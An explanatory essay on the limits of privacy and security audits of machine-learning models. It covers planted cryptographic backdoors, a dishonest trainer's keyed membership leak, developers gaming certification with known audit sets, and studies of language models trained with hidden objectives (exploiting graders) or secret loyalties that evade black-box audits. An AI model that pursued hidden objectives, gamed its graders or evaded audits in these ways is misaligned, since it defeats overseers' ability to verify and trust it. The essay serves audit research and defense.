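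One proof builds the simulator $h$ in steps, starting from $h = 0$. Whenever some distinguisher of size $s$ has a correlation above $\varepsilon$ with $g - h$, the proof adds a small multiple of that distinguisher to $h$. Each addition reduces the mean squared distance between $h$ and $g$ by at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon^2$. That distance is at most 1 at the start, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the process stops after fewer than 200 additions. When it stops, no distinguisher of size $s$ has a correlation above $\varepsilon$ with $g - h$.

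The lemma implies that an auditor may be unable to tell whether a larger attacker could read people's secrets. Suppose a complicated function of each person's record determines their secret in one population, and a fair coin determines it in another. If the simulator for the first population is the constant ½, an auditor of size $s$ will get practically the same results from both. Yet a large enough attacker can read every secret in the first population, while nobody can learn anything about a secret from a record in the second. More generally, whatever attacks of size $s$ find, a simple relationship between record and secret would have produced the same findings.

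The simulator is also larger than the distinguishers it fools. To cover larger attackers, an auditor would need a simulator that fools distinguishers larger than itself, and Trevisan and colleagues' threshold functions seem to rule that out.

### Simulators that fool larger distinguishers

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) proves that a simulator can fool distinguishers much larger than itself, and calls such a simulator a supersimulator. In the paper's main example, every function $g$ has, for some $s$, a simulator of size at most $s$ that fools all distinguishers of size up to $s^{100}$, with an error of 0.1. If $s$ were 1,000, the simulator would fool distinguishers of size up to $10^{300}$. The result was already implicit in a 2021 paper on algorithmic fairness that Dwork co-wrote, but nobody had explored what it meant for complexity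 theory.

It doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound, because the quantifiers come in a different order:

- In the lower bound, for every size $s$ there is a function $g$ that no simulator of size $s$ can imitate well enough to fool somewhat larger distinguishers.
- In the new result, for every function $g$ there is a size $s$ at which a simulator can do this.

The threshold polynomial shows how both can hold. To defeat simulators of size 1,000, a designer picks a polynomial with somewhat more than 1,000 coefficients. A circuit about $n$ times larger, apart from logarithmic factors, can compute that polynomial exactly. Once the polynomial is fixed, we can choose a simulator size large enough to compute it, and the polynomial can then serve as its own simulator. Defeating simulators of that size would take a different polynomial. So a designer can put a jump just above any size chosen in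 advance, but no single function has a large jump above every size.

The proof repeats the step-by-step construction with progressively larger distinguishers. Whenever a larger distinguisher can tell the simulator from $g$, the construction adds that distinguisher to the simulator, then tests the result against even larger ones. Each addition again reduces the distance to $g$, so there can be fewer than 200 additions at an error of 0.1. In *Supersimulators*, an earlier version of the work, Dwork and Tankala (2025) point out that the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues has a related intuition, since in both cases accuracy can't make too many large jumps as size varies.

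Each round may raise the simulator's size to roughly its hundredth power, so the theorem guarantees only that a suitable $s$ exists somewhere between $n$ and $n^{10^{300}}$. For 1,000-bit records, a table that lists the secret of every possible record is a perfect simulator, and its $2^{1000}$ entries put it far below the upper limit of that range. At any realistic record length, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing that such a table doesn't already provide.

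A version for the distinguishing game itself has a narrower range. The attacker gets several samples, all from one of two distributions, and has to say which. Dwork and Tankala prove that, for some circuit size, the best advantage of an attacker of that size is close to what an unlimited attacker would get against a pair of substitute distributions, which circuits of that size can barely tell from the originals. For two samples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two advantages are within 0.2 of each other, and the search for the right size may have to cover a factor of 2 raised to some multiple of 100. Even if the exponent is only 100, the factor is about $10^{30}$.

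### Only twenty doublings

These theorems establish that the advantage is stable at some sizes, but an auditor can't tell whether hers is one of them.

Going from 1,000 parameters to a billion takes only about 20 doublings. A limit of 100 jumps rules out nothing there, since all 20 could lower the best loss by 0.01, or even by 0.05. She would need 101 doublings, ending at about $2.5 \times 10^{33}$ parameters, to be sure that at least one lowers it by less than 0.01. There can be at most ten jumps of 0.1 or more, so if she worries only about those, at least half of her 20 doublings are stable. But the theorem doesn't show which ones, and the next doubling after her largest network may be a jump.

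The count is also least useful after a null result. If an attack already works well and the best loss has fallen to 0.05, only five more jumps of 0.01 are possible, so larger attackers can't gain much. If every attack so far has failed, the best loss is still close to 1, and a single jump could take it to 0. This happens with the parity leak when attackers are limited by how many bits they read, because the loss doesn't improve at all until they read the last relevant bit.

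All of this concerns the lowest loss achievable at each network size, but an auditor measures the loss of a network she has trained. If training stalls, the loss she measures can stay flat as size increases, even though the lowest achievable loss is falling.

### Either an attack or a defense

A different kind of theorem compares attackers and defenders with unequal resources. Even if an attacker can find inputs that fool any given model, there may be no single attack that fools them all, because each model might have its own weakness. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask when an attack that works on every model must exist.

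A defender must label an input sent by an attacker and may flag it as suspicious. A transferable attack makes every defender below a certain size mislabel inputs at a substantial rate, while the defender flags those inputs about as often as natural ones. An adversarial defense is a published model with a flagging rule. Against every attacker below a certain size, either the model labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

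For classification tasks, they prove that at least one of the two exists:

- a transferable attack of size about $S$ that works against all defenders much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or
- a defense of size about $S$ that works against all attackers much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$.

The theorem applies only when a circuit of size $\sqrt{S}/(4 \log S)$ can learn the task from examples, a circuit of size $S$ can run the resulting model, and every input has exactly one correct label.

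The proof sets up a game between small attackers and small defenders, in which the defender scores for correct labels and for telling the attacker's inputs from natural ones. The game has a value by von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the value is low, some random mixture of small attackers does well against every small defender, and if it is high, some random mixture of small defenders does well against every small attacker. A good mixture needs only about $\sqrt{S}$ circuits, each of size about $\sqrt{S}$. Combining them gives one circuit of size about $S$, which explains the quadratic gap.

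Gluch and colleagues call this good news either way, because people can use the defense if it exists and can otherwise stop looking for one at that budget. The promised protection is modest, though. With one choice of parameters, the defense either keeps its error rate on the attacker's inputs below 25% or flags them at a rate that differs from normal by at least 5 in 100,000. If no such defense exists, an attack makes small defenders wrong at least 10% of the time, with flag rates that differ from normal by less than one percentage point.

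The theorem also doesn't help an auditor extrapolate to larger attackers. In both alternatives, the larger party gets a guarantee against smaller opponents. If we loosely equate circuit size with computing operations, a defender who uses $10^{25}$ operations would get a guarantee against attackers who use less than about $3 \times 10^{12}$, which a laptop can do in about a minute. An attacker with resources close to the defender's could still succeed. The defense is also a model that somebody could build, not necessarily the model under audit.

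Even this result doesn't cover chatbots, because they perform generative tasks, in which one input can have many valid answers. The defense in the proof compares two models and treats a disagreement as a sign of an error. That works if there is only one right label, but two different essays on the same subject may both be fine. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defense when the gap in resources is a little less than quadratic. Whether every learnable generative task has one or the other at a quadratic gap is still open.

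That generative task can be defended in another way, by doing extra computation after seeing the attacker's input. A defender who does this can answer correctly, although every fixed model with a comparable training budget fails. An audit of the fixed model alone would then understate the security of the deployed system. An audit of the whole system could overstate its security if the auditor allowed a generous computation budget for each answer and the developer later reduced that budget to save money.

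### What would have to be measured

To rule out a threshold above the size of the attacks she ran, an auditor needs to know something about the model beyond the fact that those attacks failed. The easiest property to check is the number of different outputs an attacker can see. If there are only a few, as with rounded scores, the best attack is to compute the secret's average value for each output, so no threshold can lie above that attack's size. This soon becomes useless as the output grows, because a 50-bit output needs about $10^{15}$ averages. If the attacker also sees the record, the auditor needs a separate set of averages for every possible record.

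For richer outputs, the auditor would have to know how the best attack combines the parts. A small Barron constant would be enough for the approximation theorem, but she can't determine the constant from a failed attack. She could test small groups of output values. With 50 bits, she could easily check all 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. That would find a leak that shows up in two or three bits, but it would completely miss one that appears only in the parity of 25 bits. To rule out such leaks, she needs a reason, based on how the model produces its outputs, to believe that any leak must also show up in small groups. Adding noise to the output can provide that reason.

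An auditor can't rule out a successful attack by training networks at a range of sizes and measuring their loss. Each network gives only an upper bound on the best loss at its size, and she needs a lower bound. She would also need that bound at the attacker's size, and if she could get it there, she wouldn't have to extrapolate. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues assumes nearly optimal training with unlimited data and computing power, and they warn that it doesn't cover the training methods people use in practice. In 2023, they knew of no experiment that had measured how well calibrated large networks are across many groups.

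Finally, the auditor would have to know whether the model contains a secret that somebody could search for or might already hold. An attacker with one computer and two weeks could find a hidden trigger with 40 unknown bits by searching, but nobody could find one with 128 random bits that way. The auditor can't settle this by inspecting the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a flaw that no efficient auditor can detect. This holds for any model if the auditor can only query it, and for some kinds of model even if she can inspect it completely.

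The client can try to check how the trainer made the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer prove she ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers supplied by the client or by several independent servers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also requires an agreed procedure, so it doesn't help a client who hired the trainer for her ability to design one.

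## Does the auditor know what the attacker will know?

Nobody can find a trigger of 128 random bits by searching, but the person who planted it already knows it. A privacy leak can likewise be easy for one person to read and invisible to everyone else.

### A membership bit that needs a key

Suppose a dishonest trainer builds a hospital's model so that each answer about a record ends in digits that look like rounding noise. The digits contain a number $r$, chosen at random each time, and one more bit,

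$$c = b \oplus F_k(r).$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. $F$ is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret 128-bit key $k$ to turn $r$ into a bit that looks random. The $\oplus$ operation flips $b$ whenever $F_k(r)$ is 1.

$c$ looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. If no efficient distinguisher can tell $F_k$ from a truly random function with advantage above $\gamma$, then no efficient attacker can learn $b$ from $c$ with advantage above $2\gamma$, apart from the tiny chance that some $r$ repeats. An attacker given the 16-byte key as advice can compute $F_k(r)$, undo the flip and recover $b$ every time.

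A thief who has 88 of the key's 128 bits can find the rest by checking the $2^{40}$ remaining candidates against 60 records whose membership she already knows. A wrong key would fit all 60 with probability $2^{-60}$. This search takes one computer about 13 days, as does the search for a 40-bit seed.

The auditor's null result is correct for attackers without the key. A certificate of computational differential privacy is also correct for them if the rest of the model leaks nothing, because they can't tell $c$ from a random bit. Neither protects against the trainer. Ordinary differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would rule out this design, since it limits even a key-holder to an advantage of 0.050, provided she doesn't also know the random noise used in training.

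### What advice buys when the secret comes later

Once the trainer has fixed $k$, some short program contains it. Cryptographers avoid this problem, as they do with hash collisions, by drawing the secret at random after the attacker has prepared her advice, so the advice can describe the system but not the secret.

It still helps. Take a generator with $N$ possible seeds. Trying $T$ of them gives an advantage of about $T/N$. In 2010, De, Trevisan and Tulsiani, in *Time space tradeoffs for attacks against one-way functions and PRGs*, proved that every generator also has a fast distinguisher with advantage $\varepsilon$ that needs only about

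$$S \approx \varepsilon^2 N$$

bits of advice, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. (This $\varepsilon$ is an advantage, not the privacy parameter.)

A rough calculation explains the square. Suppose every possible string has a fixed, random-looking label of $+1$ or $-1$. The labels of the generator's $N$ outputs will typically have a surplus of about $\sqrt{N}$ of one sign, so guessing from the label alone gives an advantage of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. If we sort the strings into $S$ groups by their first few bits, each group has a surplus of about $\sqrt{N/S}$, and one bit of advice per group records its sign. With the signs known, the surpluses add up to $S\sqrt{N/S} = \sqrt{SN}$, so the advantage is $\sqrt{S/N}$. Setting that equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $S = \varepsilon^2 N$.

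For the generator with a 40-bit seed in the previous section, an auditor needed 18 minutes to try $2^{30}$ seeds and reach an advantage of 0.001. An attacker with about $2^{20}$ bits of advice, or 130 kilobytes, gets roughly the same advantage from a single lookup.

De and colleagues give an example for AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. An attacker who tries $2^{60}$ keys has an advantage of about $2^{-68}$ in telling the cipher from a random permutation. If she has a precomputed table of $2^{49}$ entries, she can get an advantage of $2^{-40}$ with two queries, two table lookups and three simple operations. That is still tiny, but it is more than 200 million times as large.

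They also proved a limit. For some generators, every attack that uses the generator only by running it must satisfy

$$S \cdot T \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \lesssim \sqrt{ST/N}.$$

Under this limit, an attacker with $2^{60}$ bits of advice and $2^{60}$ runs of the generator could gain an advantage of up to about 0.06 if the seed has 128 bits, but only $2^{-68}$ if it has 256. The known attack reaches the limit only when the attacker spends almost no time, and De and colleagues leave open how far an attacker can use more time to make up for less advice.

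A public random value also helps the defender. Suppose the users of a generator pick one of $K$ versions at random after the attacker has prepared. De and colleagues prove that, for large $K$, the attacker then needs either $T \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 N$ or $S \cdot T \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 K N$. Her advice has to cover all $K$ versions, so most of it is useless against the one chosen.

### Attacks that nobody could afford to find

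Preparing good advice can take far more work than using it, but the usual definition of concrete security leaves out the preparation and counts only the attack's running time and the length of its program.

Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, worked out the consequences for P-256, an elliptic curve used in digital signatures. The standard attack finds a secret key in about $2^{128}$ steps. An attacker with the right table of about $2^{86}$ points would need only about $2^{86}$ steps, so by the usual definition the curve doesn't have the 128-bit security people attribute to it. But building the table takes about $2^{170}$ steps, far more than the standard attack. AES-128 has a similar gap, with an attack that takes about $2^{86}$ steps after about $2^{128}$ steps of preparation. That attack uses a method Martin Hellman published in 1980, and *The Function-Inversion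 Problem* describes it as the best known attack with preparation.

Bernstein and Lange don't think any of this endangers users. They object to the definition, which treats an attack as available even if nobody could ever find it.

Defenders of the definition point out that real attackers do prepare. MIT's *Non Uniform Computation* makes that case and adds that a proof against stronger adversaries is worth having whenever cryptographers can get one. A defender might also argue that one table can be used against many keys. Bernstein and Lange reply that even when the work of building the P-256 table is spread over $2^{40}$ keys, about a trillion, it still comes to $2^{130}$ steps per key, which is more than attacking each key separately would take.

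They also argue that overestimating attackers can be unsafe, because a user with a limited budget who strengthens one part of a system against an attack that can't happen may have to leave another part weaker against attacks that can.

Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes to the definition. The first is to measure an attack by chip area multiplied by time, which counts the hardware needed to store huge tables and removes nearly all of their benefit. The second is to count an attack only if a small program could produce it with reasonable resources. Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, also object to unrestricted advice, which they call "unnatural and undesirable" in proofs meant for practical use. Referees for three cryptography conferences wrote negative reports on Bernstein and Lange's paper.

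For an audit, Bernstein and Lange seem right about knowledge that an attacker would have to compute. But the trainer of the hospital's model picked its key instead of computing it. Bernstein and Lange discuss a similar case, a hash function whose manufacturer has planted a collision. No small program would print that collision, but the manufacturer knows it. So an auditor can safely ignore a table that takes $2^{170}$ steps to build, but not a 16-byte key that somebody could steal or buy.

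### How many reference records does an attacker need?

Most privacy attackers have neither a key nor a giant table, but they may well have reference records drawn from the same population as the training data. These records help an attacker judge whether a model's response to someone's record is unusual. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) asked how many reference records an attacker needs.

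They study the task from Gaucher and colleagues' example, in which a data holder publishes an estimate of the average of $n$ records with $d$ numbers each. The estimate is the sample average plus noise whose standard deviation is $\rho$ times that of the data. The attacker sees the published estimate, one person's record and $m$ reference records, and has to say whether that person was in the data. The threshold for success is very low, since she only has to be right 51% of the time for members and 51% for non-members.

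An attacker who knows the population exactly would use the score

$$(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\hat\mu - \mu),$$

where $x$ is the person's record, $\mu$ the true average and $\hat\mu$ the published one. The matrix $\Sigma$, called the covariance, describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. This is the score from that earlier example, adjusted so that highly variable combinations of numbers count for less.

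The average gap between members and non-members is again about $d/n$. The standard deviation is now about $\sqrt{d(1/n + \rho^2)}$, so the gap measured in standard deviations is

$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d(1/n + \rho^2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n + n^2\rho^2}}.$$

Attacks become possible when $d$ reaches roughly $n + n^2\rho^2$. Far below that, even an attacker with perfect knowledge of the population fails.

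The paper's main result is that the same expression also gives the number of reference records. If $d$ is large enough for the fully informed attacker to succeed, an attacker who has to learn about the population from samples needs at least

$$m \gtrsim n + n^2\rho^2$$

of them, up to a constant factor. Making the records longer doesn't reduce this number. If she already knows the covariance and lacks only the average, about $\min(n, 1/\rho^2)$ are enough. For $n = 1{,}000$ training records, and leaving out the constants, the two formulas give:

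| Noise $\rho$ | Reference records needed, covariance unknown | Reference records needed, covariance known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 91,000 | 11 |

Learning the covariance takes many reference records because unrelated people can resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with membership. In genetic data, for example, shared ancestry could make a nonmember's record look much like the published average. If $k$ hidden combinations of numbers vary enormously, chance resemblances along them obscure the much smaller effect of membership. The attacker has to identify those combinations and discount them, which takes at least $k$ reference records.

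Ordinary privacy audits don't operate at this scale. According to Haghifam and colleagues, auditors train each reference model on about $n$ records, often taken from a shared pool of only $2n$. Most of the auditors' attacks use a fixed score, such as the model's loss on a record, and need the reference data only to set the cutoff between "member" and "non-member". Records beyond a few times $n$ would not improve such an attack.

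An attacker with more data can do better if she uses it to build the score itself and if the noise in the published result is much larger than ordinary sampling error. Suppose the hospital's auditor has 2,000 records and reports a null result. Under the conditions in the bottom row of the table, that is about a fiftieth of the records a successful attack would need, but an insurer or a national health registry might have millions. The auditor can't learn what the registry could do by training more reference models on the same 2,000 records, even if her results have leveled off.

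Nobody has shown that a gap this large exists for neural networks. Even for averages, Haghifam and colleagues prove only that no single attack with few reference records works for every population and every suitable way of adding noise. They don't identify a particular publishing method that is hard to attack without a large sample. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a small reference set, but an auditor can't use it to work out how much she missed with her own set.

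### Queries, weights and training data

What an auditor knows also depends on their access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines three levels of access for incident investigators. With black-box access, an investigator has only inputs, outputs and other visible behavior. Grey-box access adds records of the deployed system, such as its logs, system prompts and tool calls. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and details of how the developer trained the model.

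In the hospital example, someone who inspects the weights might discover the leak. If the model computes $F_k$, the key must be somewhere inside it, and a determined analyst might extract it. The trainer can prevent this with public-key encryption, which uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt. The model then contains only the encryption key, so even a complete copy of the model doesn't reveal $b$.

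Knowing the training data can matter even more. Suppose the hospital publishes the exact average of 1,000 records, each with 100 numbers. An attacker who knows the population but none of the other records has an advantage of about 0.13 at best. If she has the other 999 records, she can recover the missing one by multiplying the average by 1,000 and subtracting the records she has.

The best-known comparison of access levels for finding hidden behavior comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue whatever it believed its automated graders would reward, even where users wouldn't want it. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told how it had been trained. The three teams with access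 to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team might have been unlucky or less skilled. And because the winning teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each kind of access helped.

Weights are useful only to an auditor who can interpret them. In *AuditBench*, some of the investigating agent's tools read or changed the model's activations. One tool collected activations from 50 general prompts and had another model describe those activations in words. But the agent did best with the varied-prompt tools mentioned earlier, which require no access to the model's internals.

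An auditor who knows what to look for can get a different result with the same access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested query-only audits of models trained to secretly serve one party's interests, giving auditors one of four levels of information. At the three lower levels, both fixed prompts and an automated auditing agent missed the loyalty. Auditors detected it only when they knew whose interests the model served. Even then the evidence was messy, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers more often before the training than after it.

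"Query access" can also mean different things. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the auditor to look for planted flaws in medical prediction models. It couldn't see weights or files, and the researchers stripped error messages of details that might have revealed where the flaw was. But it could submit any inputs and get back a precise score for each, which is much more information than a patient gets from seeing only "high risk" or "low risk". The study also included a white-box test, but only on two networks without a planted flaw, so that test can't show whether weights would have helped the auditor find one.

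### When the developer has seen the test

The discussion so far has covered auditors who might know too little. An audit can also fail because the model's developer knows too much about the audit.

The upper bound of 0.57% on a chatbot's harm rate after 520 clean test prompts holds only if the auditor drew the prompts independently of the model. If the developer had the list in advance, she could train the model to refuse exactly those prompts. An unsafe model would then pass as reliably as a safe one, so the clean result would be no evidence of safety. If she had seen only half the list, the auditor could still use the other 260 prompts, but the bound would rise to 1.15%.

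*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem in audits that use cryptographic proofs. These proofs let a company show, without revealing its model, that the model passed a test and that customers are using the same model the auditor tested. A dishonest company that knew the audit set could get a model certified as more than 99% accurate when it was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data from the same population.

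The cryptography worked as designed, but it proved only that the model had done well on that dataset, which was not what the auditor wanted to know. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reliably expose the cheating. In some experiments, the company needed to know only a small part of the audit set to cheat. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

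Their remedy is to make the audit data independent of the model and its training data. The auditor draws the test data only after the company has published a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the model without revealing it. As with the generator's public random value, this order keeps anyone from preparing for the choice in advance.

Using secret questions in an audit can also reveal them to the company. If it does, the auditor needs a new set for the next version of the model, and she can publish the old one so that others can check her work.

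### An auditor who knows more than any attacker

An auditor can't predict what each future attacker will know, but she can try to know more than all of them. The developer can give her the weights, the code, the safeguards' settings, a very large reference set, and all the training records except those whose membership she is testing.

Let $V$ be everything the auditor sees and $W$ what a weaker attacker sees. If the auditor can work out $W$ from $V$, then every attack on $W$ is also available to her: she computes $W$ and runs it. Therefore

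$$\max_{h} \text{Adv}\big(h(W)\big) \;\le\; \max_{h} \text{Adv}\big(h(V)\big).$$

Both sides must concern the same secret, population of records and measure of success. If computing power is limited, the auditor also needs enough to compute $W$ and run the attack. Reading the training data isn't enough for the auditor to cover an attacker who can add records to it, because such an attacker can change the model as well as observe it.

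The inequality compares the best possible attacks, so an auditor who analyzes the weights with one method and finds nothing hasn't shown that a simple query attack would fail. To show that, she needs a proof that her attack was close to the best possible given everything she knew. Without one, she should at least run the weaker attackers' methods too.

For published averages, the auditor can calculate a limit on an attacker's advantage. With 1,000 records of 200 numbers each and noise of $\rho = 0.3$, the best attack by someone who knows the population exactly has an advantage of about 0.02. No attacker who sees only the published average and the person's record can beat that, even with a million reference records. Giving the auditor the other 999 training records barely changes the figure, because the noise hides what any one typical person contributed. The null result is therefore far stronger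 than it would be for the exact average, where the same 999 records would reveal the remaining one.

A successful attack by such a well-informed auditor is harder to interpret, because the leak may be much smaller for attackers with realistic access, as it was in *Adversary Instantiation*. A developer who fixes every leak such an auditor finds may give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody outside the company could carry out.

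The developer also can't give the auditor a secret that the developer doesn't have. If an outside contractor trained the hospital's model and kept the key, the hospital can hand over every file it owns and the auditor will still know less than the contractor.

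## Can outside testing verify a privacy guarantee?

Suppose the contractor who trained the hospital's model claims that she used differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$. The hospital hires an auditor who can run the training program on any data but can't read its code. Differential privacy is a good test of what such an auditor can establish, because a proof gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ and a successful attack gives a lower limit.

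### From attack rates to epsilon

The auditor picks two datasets that differ in one record, often a canary that she made up for the purpose. She trains many models on each dataset, and an attack guesses which dataset each model came from. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the canary that the attack identifies correctly, and FPR the share trained without it that the attack gets wrong. Applying the definition of differential privacy to all the models on which the attack answers "canary" gives

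$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Swapping the two datasets gives a second bound, and the auditor keeps the larger. She has a limited number of runs, so she replaces each rate with the less favorable end of its confidence interval. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, describe this as the usual conversion, using Clopper–Pearson intervals.

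Here are some possible results from 1,000 runs on each dataset, with a 95% limit on each rate and $\delta$ small enough to ignore:

| Correct detections | False alarms | Epsilon from the raw rates | Epsilon she can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | unlimited | 5.8 |

The third attack is right only 52% of the time overall, but it refutes the contractor's claim, because an algorithm with $\varepsilon = 1$ is very unlikely to produce so many detections with so few false alarms.

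With 1,000 runs on each side, an auditor can't report a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ above about 5.8, even with a perfect attack. After no errors in 1,000 runs, the true error rate could still be 0.3%, and $\ln(0.997/0.003)$ is about 5.8. If both error limits must hold together with 95% confidence, the bound drops to 5.6. To report a bound of 8, the auditor would need a perfect attack and about 9,000 runs on each side. Each further unit of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of runs by about 2.7.

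The attack in the top row did no better than chance, so she reports zero. The true $\varepsilon$ could still be 8, or the program might add no noise at all. A low audit figure is therefore not a privacy guarantee. In one setting, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audited value of 0.086 for a language model whose training guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 5$. Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.086 would limit every attacker to an advantage of 0.043, but a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$ allows an advantage of up to 0.987.

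An audit's lower limit on $\varepsilon$ can also be too high. Most attacks give each model a score, and the auditor has to choose a cutoff. If she tries every cutoff and keeps the one with the highest result, some of that result is luck, and the confidence level no longer applies. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) found this mistake in two recent audits that had seemed nearly tight. The best valid method gave a lower limit 74% smaller where the proved $\varepsilon$ was 1, and 12% smaller where it was 10. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the cutoff on one set of runs and measuring the rates on another.

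### Giving the adversary more power

Most of these audits concern DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. At each step, the program computes each example's gradient, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$, sums the results, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation proportional to $C$. Because of the limit, no single record can shift the sum by more than $C$. The usual privacy proof assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step.

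*Adversary Instantiation*, the 2021 audit by Nasr and others, reached the proved limit in its strongest setting, where the attacker chooses the canary's gradient directly. She can give it length $C$ and the same direction at every step, then check whether the noisy sums lean in that direction. Because this attack reaches the limit, nobody can prove a tighter limit for DP-SGD without assuming more about the attacker or the training.

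These audits took a great many runs. A 2023 follow-up by Nasr and others greatly reduced the number by using what is known about the noise. With full batches, an attacker who sees every step has to tell apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance $\mu$ apart. Any pair of error rates then determines $\mu$:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR}),$$

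where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and FNR is the share of canaries missed.

Suppose $\mu$ is 1, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 4.38$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With the cutoff halfway between the means, both error rates are 31%, and after 1,000 runs on each side their upper limits are about 33%. The general formula then gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of only 0.7, while the formula for normal noise gives $\mu \ge 0.86$, or an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.7. Without assuming normal noise, the auditor would have to observe outputs that occur a few times in 100,000 runs with the canary and about once in two million without it. The formula for normal noise needs far fewer runs, but it relies on the shape of the noise, which a faulty program might get wrong.

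*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that audits come within 30% of the proved limit under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. It calls this "surprisingly pessimistic" because developers often accept a large $\varepsilon$ in the hope that the true value is much smaller.

### Auditing in one training run

Even a thousand training runs are too many for an audit of a large language model. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced an audit that needs only one. The auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include each canary (a test example) in the training data, then uses the trained model to guess how the coins landed. Liu and colleagues later improved this method.

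If $\delta = 0$, she can guess each coin correctly with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This holds even if someone tells her how all the other coins landed, since the two remaining possibilities are datasets that differ in one record. She can therefore treat the guesses almost as if they were independent. If 620 of 1,000 are right, the lower confidence limit on her accuracy is 59.4%, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.594/0.406)$, or 0.38. If all 1,000 are right, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is again 5.8.

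The original method does worse when $\delta$ is above zero because it adds a penalty that grows with the number of canaries. When Xiang and colleagues tested it on a simple mechanism with $\varepsilon = 3.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it gave no meaningful result with more than 100 canaries. They removed the penalty by proving that no algorithm with the claimed guarantee lets the auditor make fewer errors than an idealized algorithm that sends each coin through its own independent noisy channel.

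They also corrected the method to account for how auditors select guesses. Auditors usually keep only their most confident guesses, which should be more accurate than average even if the algorithm is as private as claimed. The corrected method reached the proved limit for Gaussian noise in a single run once there were enough canaries. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) took a different approach and recovered 63% to 84% of the proved limit for DP-SGD. With 100 canaries, it got a tighter result than competing methods did with nearly 2,500. It also caught faulty programs that earlier one-run audits had missed.

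A single run can't reveal every leak, however many canaries the auditor uses. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coins as a message that the auditor tries to read through a noisy channel. As in the earlier parity examples, an algorithm that publishes only the parity of the auditor's 1,000 coins reveals nothing about any single coin. But someone who knows the other 999 can work out the last one, so the algorithm has no privacy under the definition. Repeated runs in which only one canary changes would expose the leak immediately. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) likewise notes that for some algorithms, estimates from one-run audits seem to stay below the true $\varepsilon$ even with unlimited canaries.

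### What a remaining gap can mean

If an audit finds a privacy loss (ε) of at least 0.3 and the proof guarantees at most 1.7, the attack may be weak, the proof may be loose, or the attacker in the audit may face more protection than the proof assumes.

Meta's Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, give a clear example of a weak attack. They audited Private Evolution, a method for producing synthetic text. A server sends the same 8,192 candidate texts to every user, the users' devices vote for the ones closest to their own records, and the server sees only noisy totals. The proved limit was 1.695 throughout. On Yelp reviews, with a million trials on each side, they got the following results:

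| What the auditor did | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|
| Left the list of candidates unchanged | 0.27 |
| Added the best-chosen paraphrases of a real user's texts | 0.56 |
| Invented a user whose records were random strings, and added similar strings | 1.11 |

The privacy mechanism was the same in all three cases. An auditor who had stopped at 0.27 might have concluded that the proof overstated the privacy loss by a factor of six. The random strings worked better because no real user votes for them, so the canary's votes stand out. Aketi and colleagues reported the highest result from five canaries in each case, but tested each canary at a stricter confidence level to account for picking the highest.

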